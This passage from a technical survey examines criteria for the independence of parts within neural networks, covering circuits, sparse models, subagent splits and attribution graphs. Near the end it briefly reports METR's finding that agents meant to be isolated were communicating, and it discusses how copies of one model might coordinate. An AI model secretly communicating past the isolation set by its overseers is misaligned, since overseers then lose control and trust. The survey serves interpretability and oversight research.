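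The number of possibilities to search also grows combinatorially with the number of variables. The author replies that an efficient method must exist, because people recognise agents in complicated scenes. People can do this, but they use a lot of prior knowledge, which this method was designed to do without. They can also prod something to see whether it reacts, while the program only observes. The author thought interventions were promising but left them for later, and the method has yet to find agents in real-world data.

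### Modules that single neurons don't show

In trained networks, it isn't clear which variables to cluster. Neurons are the obvious choice, but most neurons in a typical network respond to a mixture of things. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that such networks can still be modular, though researchers have often concluded from the mixed responses that they aren't.

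They take the activity of a layer of D neurons as a list of D numbers, multiply it by a matrix Q, and split the result into three blocks. One block is for function A, one for function B, and a residual block holds everything else. They define three levels of modularity by what Q may do:

- At the unit level, Q may only reorder the neurons, so each neuron belongs to a single block.
- At the orthogonal level, Q may rotate the space of activity, so a block consists of weighted combinations of neurons.
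- At the linear level, Q may also stretch and skew the space, up to a limit on the distortion.

Each level includes the one before it. To test a split, the team borrowed the idea of double dissociation from neurology, where damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. They erased one block at every time step, converted what was left back into neural activity, and measured accuracy on both tasks. The score is

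DDI = (smaller of the two on-target losses) − (larger of the two off-target losses)

or zero if this is negative.

In one experiment, ten networks of 256 units judged either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue, with about 87% accuracy. With a linear Q, erasing the motion block cut accuracy to 51% on motion but only to 84% on colour. Erasing the colour block cut it to 56% on colour and 85% on motion. The index from these averages is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the index could hardly have exceeded 0.37. Reordering and rotation both gave an index near zero.

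The team also trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks at once, using two functions to turn a unit's input into its output. The table shows the index for two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli.

| What Q may do | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Assign whole neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotate | 0.73 | 0.37 |
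| Rotate, stretch and skew | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers had described the tanh networks as lacking modules. A search for a better assignment of whole neurons raised their index only to 0.08.

The maps did not find modules everywhere, despite their flexibility. For pairs of tasks that share a computation, the highest index at any setting was 0.05. In the motion and colour networks, maps fitted to the real answers scored 0.261, compared with 0.010 for maps fitted to shuffled answers and an average of 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of distortion.

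The earlier example with bits U, V and W showed that a leak depends on the choice of variables, and rotations make this problem worse. Suppose two independent Gaussian signals have variances of 1 and 9, and one neuron carries their sum while another carries their difference. The two neurons then share 0.74 bits. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees reduces the leak to zero. Every Gaussian system has a rotation that makes all its coordinates independent, however strongly its neurons are correlated.

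A linear map allows even more choices of coordinates, because it can first give all the coordinates the same variance. Any further rotation then leaves them independent, so infinitely many divisions of the system have no leak, and we can't use independence to choose between them. Saha and colleagues choose coordinates by what they do in a task. That works, but someone has to name the two tasks first, and the search for unlabelled agents was meant to avoid such assumptions.

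The same networks show that observed dependence can differ greatly from causal dependence. An older method finds the single direction in the network's activity that best predicts the strength of the motion signal. That direction accounted for 77% of the variance in the signal, which would be about one bit of mutual information if the signal and the activity along that direction were both Gaussian. Yet erasing the direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The network either didn't use the information there or also carried it elsewhere.

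Erasing the residual block cut accuracy to about 72% on both motion and colour, so both tasks also depended on a shared component outside their separate blocks.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. The experiments on vision and language models examined which inputs lay close together in each block. They did not test ablation (the erasing of a part), although the paper's abstract says that functions in these models separate under it. For language, the team fitted Q so that paraphrases would lie close together in a meaning block, and sentences with the same grammatical structure would do so in a grammar block. The language models were Pythia (160 million and 410 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion).

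In GPT-2 XL, assigning whole units to blocks did not separate grammar from meaning. With a linear map, nearest neighbours in the meaning block were grammatical matches about 5% as often as those in the grammar block. Nearest neighbours in the grammar block were paraphrases about 21% as often as those in the meaning block, so the grammar block still carried noticeable information about meaning. These results don't show whether the model would still get the grammar right if the meaning block were erased. The separation also varied with architecture. In Swin-Base, an image-recognition network, images close together in the style block were 16 times as likely to share a style as those close together in the content block. In the ResNet family, this ratio stayed below 1.5. Saha and colleagues name ablation experiments on such models as a natural next step.

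### Removing a circuit and testing what is left

Researchers who study language models often look for circuits, small subnetworks that each carry out one task. If a circuit performs a task alone, the rest of the network should be useless for that task once the circuit is removed. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test of independence in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*.

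Studies of circuits in language models describe a network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and layers that process each position separately. A circuit is a set of edges in this graph, and its complement is all the other edges. To switch off an edge, the experimenter replaces the signal it carries with zero, or with the signal from a similar input that lacks the crucial detail. In one task, the network must complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and the replacement signal comes from the same sentence with 1973 changed to 1901.

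The team ran three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit outperforms the full model on about half of the inputs, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points either way.
- Independence: across inputs, the complement's score is statistically independent of the full model's score.
- Minimality: the circuit has no edges that it could do without.

They applied these to six circuits from earlier research. Two came from networks that a compiler had built to contain a known circuit, and both passed every test. The other four came from trained networks, and none passed the equivalence test. The best of them outperformed the full model on only 24% of inputs.

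The independence test was a shuffling test with a kernel measure of dependence, HSIC, which is zero when the two scores are independent.

| Circuit | Network | HSIC | p-value | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Two layers | 0.001 | 0.669 | Passed |
| Naming the next argument in code | Four layers | 0.001 | 0.01 | Failed |
| Finding the indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.001 | 0.01 | Failed |
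| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.000 | 0.000 | Failed |

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters and was the largest network in the study. Both of its circuits failed all three tests.

The circuit with the smallest measured dependence failed most clearly. Each task has its own score, so the values aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern illustrates a general weakness of the test. Because the test has no ε, it will reject a circuit for any leak at all if there is enough data. It will also pass a circuit with a large leak if there is too little. The only trained circuit that passed was tested on 40 sequences. If each counts as one observation, the earlier rule for two-valued variables suggests the test could reliably detect only leaks above about 0.14 bits. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the test misses a real dependence.

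A failed test is also hard to interpret. Some inputs are easier than others, and that alone could make the two scores rise and fall together, even if the complement contained nothing specific to the task. Conversely, a complement that did equally well on every input would count as independent. So the test does not quite measure whether the circuit holds all of the relevant computation.

Both GPT-2 circuits still reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But the team could remove about half the edges of the circuit that handles years without making it less faithful to the model, so it was larger than necessary. When the replacement signals came from similar inputs, switching off the whole model did less damage than switching off the circuit alone. This didn't happen when the team used zeros instead. So even when dependence is measured by intervening,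 the result can partly reflect the choice of intervention.

Some later studies compare what is left outside a circuit with a baseline instead of with zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. On two sets of exam-style questions, the parts of the model outside each circuit (the complements) scored about 0.1 to 0.2 for faithfulness, where zero would mean that nothing relevant was left. Random circuits scored about the same. A test that required a score of zero would reject these circuits, but the comparison with random ones suggests that they missed little that was specific to the question.

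*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied a similar comparison to circuits for the concept of being alive, in GPT-2 and in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. When each circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, its lead over random circuits ranged from 85.6% to 93.5%. Repeating the search with different samples of data gave nearly the same circuits. Between 80% and 100% of the edges in either circuit appeared in both.

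*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes stability under fresh samples from stability under changes in method, such as a different choice of replacement signal. Ideally, a circuit would have both. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that rephrasing a task changes the circuit and that this variation is hard to reduce. It suggests that a circuit covering the whole task may be impossible to find. If so, the boundary around the part of the network that does the task depends on which sentences the experimenter used.

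*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task still works on another. It sets its tolerance by estimating how much two faithfulness scores for the same circuit can differ through sampling alone, and counts only larger shortfalls as failures. For sequence-completion tasks, this margin was between 2.8 and 7.5 percentage points. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but the margin depends on the amount of data, so it can't be used to judge whether a detectable shortfall is large enough to matter or an undetectable one is small enough to ignore.

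### Training networks to have separable parts

If the parts of ordinary networks affect each other too much, one response is to train networks whose parts are more independent. Early attempts used small networks and simple tasks. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside and weak ones between, and found that trained networks were often more clustered in this way than untrained ones. A training penalty could increase the clustering further with little loss of accuracy. In *Seeing is Believing* (2023), Liu, Gan and Tegmark, inspired by brains, placed neurons in a space and penalized longer connections more heavily. Both approaches make modules visible in the wiring, but as the case of missing links and Markov blankets showed, sparse wiring doesn't guarantee independent activity.

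Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) ran the most thorough recent experiment, reported in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform the task with every other node frozen at its average value. They accepted a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

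These circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models of similar ability. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on the task, while deleting only the circuit severely damaged it.

Even so, the circuits are not isolated. One of them selects the single or double quotation mark that closes a string. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 do nothing for this task but may matter for others, and some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in the training data. The leak here depends on which inputs the observer considers. It is close to zero on this task, but nobody has shown that it stays close to zero across all the model's inputs.

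A second circuit shows how a subsystem's surroundings can affect it through one of its intended inputs. To decide how many brackets close a nested list, the model averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text. More text dilutes the signal, so Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause mistakes, and this happened in both the circuit and the full model.

The team found it hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They have also begun to connect sparse models to existing dense ones, with preliminary results. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, which isn't true of dense models such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia.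 But one weight can take part in many circuits, so a part can be interpretable without being separate from the others.

Some methods that produce "modules" don't aim for weak interaction between them. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), each layer has several groups of neurons, and training encourages the network to use one group per input while using all of them about equally often. According to the paper, this doesn't directly create weakly interacting clusters. A strict version of the rule creates dependence, because if one of ten equally used modules is active, the other nine are not. The mutual information between the activity of any two modules is only 0.016 bits, so every pair would pass an independence test with a threshold of 0.02 bits, but the total correlation across all ten is about 1.4 bits.

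A more practical reason to separate parts is to be able to delete one. Developers may want to remove certain knowledge from a model, such as text it has memorised, and keep everything else. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tested a form of gradient masking in which repeated texts update only one set of neurons and all other texts update the rest. The resulting model was worse than an ordinary one even before anyone removed the memorisation neurons, apparently because a network needs some neurons that learn from everything. Although the memorised text was located in those neurons, removing them caused further damage because the rest of the network had come to rely on them.

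*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) deals with this reliance during training. Training examples that contain the unwanted knowledge update only a designated set of parameters. On other examples, the method temporarily sets those parameters to zero so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero permanently. According to the paper, an earlier method, gradient routing, let more of the unwanted information reach the other parameters because it blocked the learning signal at the neurons' activity but still allowed some of the weights to change. The two directions of leakage are separate engineering problems in this kind of work, since the developer must both keep knowledge from spreading out of the designated part and keep the rest of the model from depending on what is inside it.

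### One output, many sets of subagents

All of these experiments look for parts inside the network. Another approach starts from the output and asks whether it could be a compromise between several agents. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next word. The agent "prefers" the outcomes to which it gives high probability. Several subagents combine by multiplication:

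P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

The weights β sum to one, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This form suits neural networks because a language model computes a score for each word before turning the scores into probabilities, and adding scores has the same effect as multiplying distributions.

Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zeros splits in this way into any number of different subagents, for essentially any choice of weights. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.2. Here are two ways to write it as a combination of two equally weighted subagents:

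| | Yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 1, subagent A | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Split 1, subagent B | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| Split 2, subagent A | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Split 2, subagent B | 0.767 | 0.184 | 0.049 |

In the first split, one subagent is indifferent and the other makes the decision, while in the second the two have opposite preferences. Both splits produce the same output, so no amount of output data could show which is right, or whether either is. One can choose any subagent A that has no zeros and then solve for B. Specifying some of the subagents beforehand doesn't help either. Lee and colleagues prove that one can always complete the set if at least two more subagents are allowed.

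Requiring every subagent to gain from taking part might narrow the choice. Lee and colleagues say that a subagent gains if it assigns a higher average log probability to outcomes drawn from the combination than to outcomes drawn from its own distribution. The requirement can't be met when there are only two outcomes, or when subagents combine by averaging their probabilities instead of multiplying them. Some collections of subagents can't meet it under any weights.

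With three outcomes, combining two subagents can raise the average log score of both. Suppose each gives 60% probability to a shared favourite, almost 40% to a second choice of its own, and 0.01% to the other's second choice. Because each gives the other's second choice so little probability, their combination gives the shared favourite about 98%. The average log score rises from −0.97 to −0.87 bits for both.

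But the split still isn't unique. If we lower the first subagent's 60% to 58%, raise its second choice by the same amount, and adjust the other subagent to compensate, the combination is unchanged and both subagents still gain. Small enough changes always work like this because the gains vary continuously with the subagents, so whenever one such split exists, there are infinitely many.

These are theorems about distributions, so they hold for a model of any size and do not involve observation or intervention. Lee and colleagues state that the subagents in a split need not correspond to any circuit or persona inside a trained model, even though the paper names some of them after personas.

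A network's architecture makes some splits more natural than others, since each attention head contributes a particular amount to each word's score. But the 144 heads in GPT-2 small can still be divided into two groups in about 10⁴³ ways. An intervention could rule out many of these. If a group of heads supplies one factor of the output, removing the group should remove that factor and leave the other contributions unchanged. Many groupings would probably fail this test, because later heads take the output of earlier heads as input.

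## Applying the criteria to frontier-scale models

The circuit experiments above stop at models with about 4 billion parameters. Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral AI released in October 2026, has about a trillion. It is a mixture of experts, meaning its layers contain many parallel subnetworks (experts) and use only a few at a time. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which cites the developer's model card, four of 128 experts process each token (a word or piece of a word), along with one shared expert that always runs. About 52 billion parameters are active at each step.

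### Counting components and pairs

The number of components depends on what an observer decides to count. ApX, a site that lists model specifications, gives the dimensions of the previous version, Mistral Large 3, which is about two thirds the size of its successor. It has 675 billion parameters and 61 layers, with 128 attention heads per layer and 4,096 neurons per expert. If all 61 layers had experts, those experts alone would hold 693 billion parameters, so a few layers must be of the ordinary kind. Assuming 58 layers with experts, which fits the total, the counts are:

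| Component | Number | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 675 billion | 2.3 × 10²³ |
| Neurons in experts and ordinary layers | 31 million | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Learned features | 1 to 30 million | 5 × 10¹¹ to 4.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Attention heads | 7,808 | 30 million |
| Experts | 7,482 | 28 million |

Parameters are the wrong level at which to test for independence. After training, each parameter has the same value on every input, so its entropy is zero, and so is its mutual information with any other variable.

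Experts seem to be natural subsystems, and there are few enough to test every pair. Their number is also a poor guide to a model's size. Qwen3-30B-A3B has less than a twentieth of the parameters of Mistral Large 3, but *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that it has 48 layers of 128 experts, or 6,144 in total. However, experts compete for a fixed number of places, which makes them dependent by design, like the competing modules described earlier. If a router picked four of 128 experts at random, the mutual information between any two in a layer would be only about 0.00005 bits, while the total correlation of the layer would be 2.3 bits.

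The experts also do not each have a separate function. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that contribute most to a model's processing of mathematics, medicine, code and other kinds of text. In six models, the neurons specific to one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also held neurons specific to other kinds.

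Learned features are units in a second network, which researchers train to reproduce the outputs of a model's layers while using only a few units at a time. Many of these units respond to a recognisable concept. Researchers choose the number of units, which affects what the features are. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. Features tended to be more specific when the second network had more units, so N can grow while the model stays the same.

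### Screening a million features

A million features is a realistic number. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained 1,048,576 features for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, using 65,536 for each of its 16 layers.

A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, an observer must test each pair at a significance level of 10⁻¹³. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 with 80% probability then takes about 690,000 observations, compared with 78,000 for one pair tested alone. Calculating every correlation takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 23 minutes on one H100, a common AI chip, at the speed Ameisen and colleagues assume in their cost estimates.

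This calculation treats the features as roughly Gaussian, but real features are inactive on nearly all tokens. Suppose each token activates 100 of the million features, so that a given feature is active on one token in 10,000. Two unrelated features are then active together on about one token in 100 million, and two with a correlation of 0.01 on about one in a million. Distinguishing the two cases takes about 11 million tokens, which is still feasible, since Draye and colleagues trained their features on 300 million.

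Suppression is much harder to detect. If one feature always prevents another from activating, their correlation is only −0.0001, because they would rarely have activated together anyway. An observer needs about three billion tokens to be confident that the missing overlaps aren't due to chance.

A fixed threshold in bits fails for features this rare. Each feature's on/off state has an entropy of about 0.0015 bits, so with ε at 0.01 bits every pair counts as independent, including two exact copies. The emergency stop in the agent-finding program had the same problem, but here it affects every component.

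Even if a system passed the correlation screen, we could infer little about the whole system, because a million features with correlations of 0.01 are far outside the range where the pair sum is reliable. To bring N times the correlation down to one, the screen would have to detect correlations of 10⁻⁶, which takes about 7 × 10¹³ observations, or about twice the number of tokens used to train Qwen3.

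Testing larger groups of features soon becomes impractical. Testing all groups of three would take about 20 years on the same chip, though a company with thousands of chips could finish in days. Testing all groups of four would take about 6.5 million years on one chip. Tests of groups of any fixed size can also miss dependence like that of the parities described earlier.

One conditional test that takes little compute is to invert the correlation matrix, which gives the linear dependence between each pair of features given all the others. This takes about 1.7 million observations and perhaps an hour at the same speed, if memory and rounding errors don't interfere. But it tests conditional independence only if the variables are Gaussian. Redundant copies of a signal also cause the same problem as before, and Draye and colleagues note that similar features often appear in several layers.

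Without the linear assumption, testing a single 40-bit boundary requires the roughly 5 × 10¹² observations calculated earlier, and there are about 10¹⁹² ways to choose 40 features from a million. If the activations are continuous, the hardness theorems also rule out any test that works without assumptions about the model.

### Which inputs the observer chooses

A language model's forward pass, the computation that turns a text into scores for the next token, is deterministic apart from rounding. Chance normally enters only when the software uses those scores to pick a token. A single input therefore leaves no uncertainty to measure, just as a single known history in the Game of Life leaves none. So a leak inside the network is defined only relative to a range of inputs that the observer has chosen.

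Determinism also causes problems for two of the criteria. The complete state of one layer, across all positions in the text, determines everything the later layers do. It is therefore an exact Markov blanket between the earlier and later layers for any input, though it separates stages of a calculation and has nothing to do with agents. Dobrushin's condition, by contrast, is too hard to meet. Changing one component either leaves another unchanged or changes it with certainty, so each influence is 0 or 1, and a single working connection violates the condition. Adding noise could give intermediate values, but the result would then depend on the amount of noise.

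In practice, the neurons that contribute most depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Zhou and colleagues split sets of documents in half, ranked neurons by the size of their contribution on each half, and kept the top 6.25%. The resulting sets of neurons overlapped by 58–74% when both halves were the same kind of text, but by only 15–24% when the text was of different kinds. Chance would give about 6%. Format also mattered. Multiple-choice questions and free-form writing on similar material shared only about 35% of their top neurons, averaged over several cutoffs. An observer who grouped neurons by joint activity would probably draw different boundaries using medical questions than using computer code.

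Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two individual features that both responded to the word "green" and promoted similar words. When the researchers suppressed the first, a model asked for the colour of grass still answered "green", but when they suppressed the second, it answered "red". The first feature would have looked unconnected to the answer if they had tested it only on the question about grass, but it mattered when the question was about the code that computers use for green.

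To tell such features apart, the researchers ranked each one's connections by their strength and by how often the connected features are active together in a sample of text. They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to pick from groups of three to five features the one that would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw the connections. Despite this improvement, most of the causal structure remains unpredicted. The ranking also can't reflect anything missing from the sample.

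Rare inputs are the most worrying gap. Ameisen and colleagues checked which features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. If two features never were, we can be 95% confident only that they are active together on fewer than one token in 50 million. In a service that handles a trillion tokens a day, that could still happen up to 20,000 times daily. This estimate also assumes that users' text resembles the sample, but someone trying to break a safeguard will look for text that doesn't. Many of the strongest connections in the study linked features that were never active together in the sample, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed crucial tokens.

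### Cutoffs in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues developed at Anthropic and applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, provide the nearest thing to a threshold in use on a commercial model. An attribution graph describes how a model reached one output on one prompt. It has a node for each active feature and each prompt token, and its edges show how much each node contributes directly to later ones. Error nodes represent the part of the layers' output that the learned features fail to reproduce.

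To decide what to keep, the researchers ignore the signs of the edges and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. They put the results in a matrix, A, and add up the paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

This resembles the series behind Dobrushin's condition, except that the incoming influences sum to exactly one. The series still has a finite sum because paths run only forward through the network and must end. Because of the scaling, B measures the share of a node's input that came from each source but not the size of that input, so the cutoffs don't translate into bits.

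The default is to keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but about one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, and say that they made it by hand to keep the graphs readable without losing important paths. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, different node cutoffs gave:

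| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from non-error nodes still in the graph. At the default cutoff, about 30% of that input comes from errors or deleted nodes. The 181 nodes lost between the first and third rows each carry about 0.08% of the influence on average, but about 15% together. A rule that dropped every node below 0.1% would probably have removed most of them.

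The features miss a large part of the model's computation even before any pruning. With 30 million features, the error in reproducing the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer research model with 10 million features, the error was 11.5%, and when the features fully replaced the original neurons, the model's top next-token choice stayed the same in only half of the test cases. On one prompt that disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model moved information between places in the text.

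The errors can affect performance, so they can't be treated as harmless noise. The post *what is the functional role of sae errors* studied a grammar circuit in Gemma-2 2B, using a related kind of learned feature. Removing the error nodes destroyed the circuit's performance, and restoring a narrow group of features repaired it completely. Errors also build up across layers. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both the original model and its replacement, and the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later but increasingly diverged in later layers. The layers seem to magnify errors, whereas mixing made old errors fade in Boyen and Koller's systems.

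Results from 2026 look better, but they come from much smaller models. Draye and colleagues report a completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, and do not claim a similar result at the scale of a commercial model.

Other recent studies use different cutoffs:

- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops every edge below a fixed ε, in a model with 4 billion parameters.
- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs don't fit easily in memory.
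- *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) offers both a fixed threshold and a fixed share of the total for each pair of layers. It recommends the fixed threshold when the scale is comparable across layers.

A cutoff that keeps a fixed share of the total influence adapts to the size of the graph, but it can keep very different numbers of nodes. In an image-generating model, *DifFRACT* (2026) found that the same 80% cutoff left a median of 310 nodes when the target was an image feature and 493 when it was a text feature, although the text graphs had started out smaller. Influence was more evenly spread among the text features, so it took more of them to reach 80%. The size of a pruned graph is therefore a poor guide to how many parts of the model are involved.

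### Many copies of one model

Parts of a single model depend on each other because signals pass between them and because they respond to the same input. A company may also run thousands of copies of one model at once, and these copies can depend on each other even when no signals pass between them, because they have the same weights.

Suppose an observer thinks a new model is equally likely to have or lack a certain flaw. Each copy of the model fails a task 90% of the time if the flaw exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The results of two copies on separate machines then have 0.32 bits of mutual information. For 1,000 copies, the total correlation is about 530 bits. As with the earlier noisy copies of a hidden bit, the results are independent once the observer knows whether the flaw exists, provided that the copies receive unrelated inputs and make their random choices separately. If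 they all receive the same prompt, the observer must also condition on the prompt.

Critch's infiltration handles copies of the same model correctly if the weights count as part of each copy's interior, because another copy's state then adds nothing to the prediction of that copy's next state. The agent-finding program would merge the copies, as it merged identical solar panels. Merging them may be the right choice for estimating the risk that every copy fails at once, but not for finding out whether the copies can coordinate by exchanging messages.

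The observer can test for a channel between two copies by changing what one reads and checking whether the other's output changes. Correlation alone won't reveal a channel, because the copies are correlated even without one. A plan to isolate the copies isn't evidence that they are isolated in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating.

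### The criteria compared

In this table, N is the number of components. The last column gives the largest system in the studies discussed above or, for the two conditions that come from theorems, the range the theorems cover.

| Criterion | What it measures | How the cost grows | How the permitted leak changes | Largest system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise dependence | Bits shared by two components | N² tests | Shrinks as 1/N² per pair, to keep the sum fixed | Brain scans with thousands of voxels |
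| Total correlation | Bits shared across the whole system | Exponentially in general; N² couplings in a pairwise model | Shrinks as 1/N per component, to keep the total fixed | About 120 retinal neurons |
| Dobrushin's condition | Total influence on each component | N² influences | Sum stays below 1 for any N | Mathematical models of any size |
| Spectral independence | Combined correlations, including when some values are known | Up to 3ᴺ matrices | Limit η stays fixed for any N | Mathematical models of any size |
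| Markov blanket or infiltration | Bits that cross without going through the boundary | About 3ᴺ/2 possible boundaries; observations grow exponentially with boundary size | Fixed ε for one boundary; shrinks with the number of time steps if leaks are summed | Simulations with a few simple agents |
| Double dissociation | Whether erasing one block spares the other block's task | N² numbers to fit | No set limit | Networks of 256 units |
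| Circuit independence test | Whether the rest of the network still tracks the full model's score | Runs of the model on each input | Zero for any N | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters |
| Circuit compared with random circuits | How much more of the behaviour the circuit reproduces | Runs of the model for each circuit | Set by the random circuits | Models with 3 to 4 billion parameters |
| Attribution-graph cutoff | Share of influence on one output | In proportion to the number of active features | About 20% of influence for any N | Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features |
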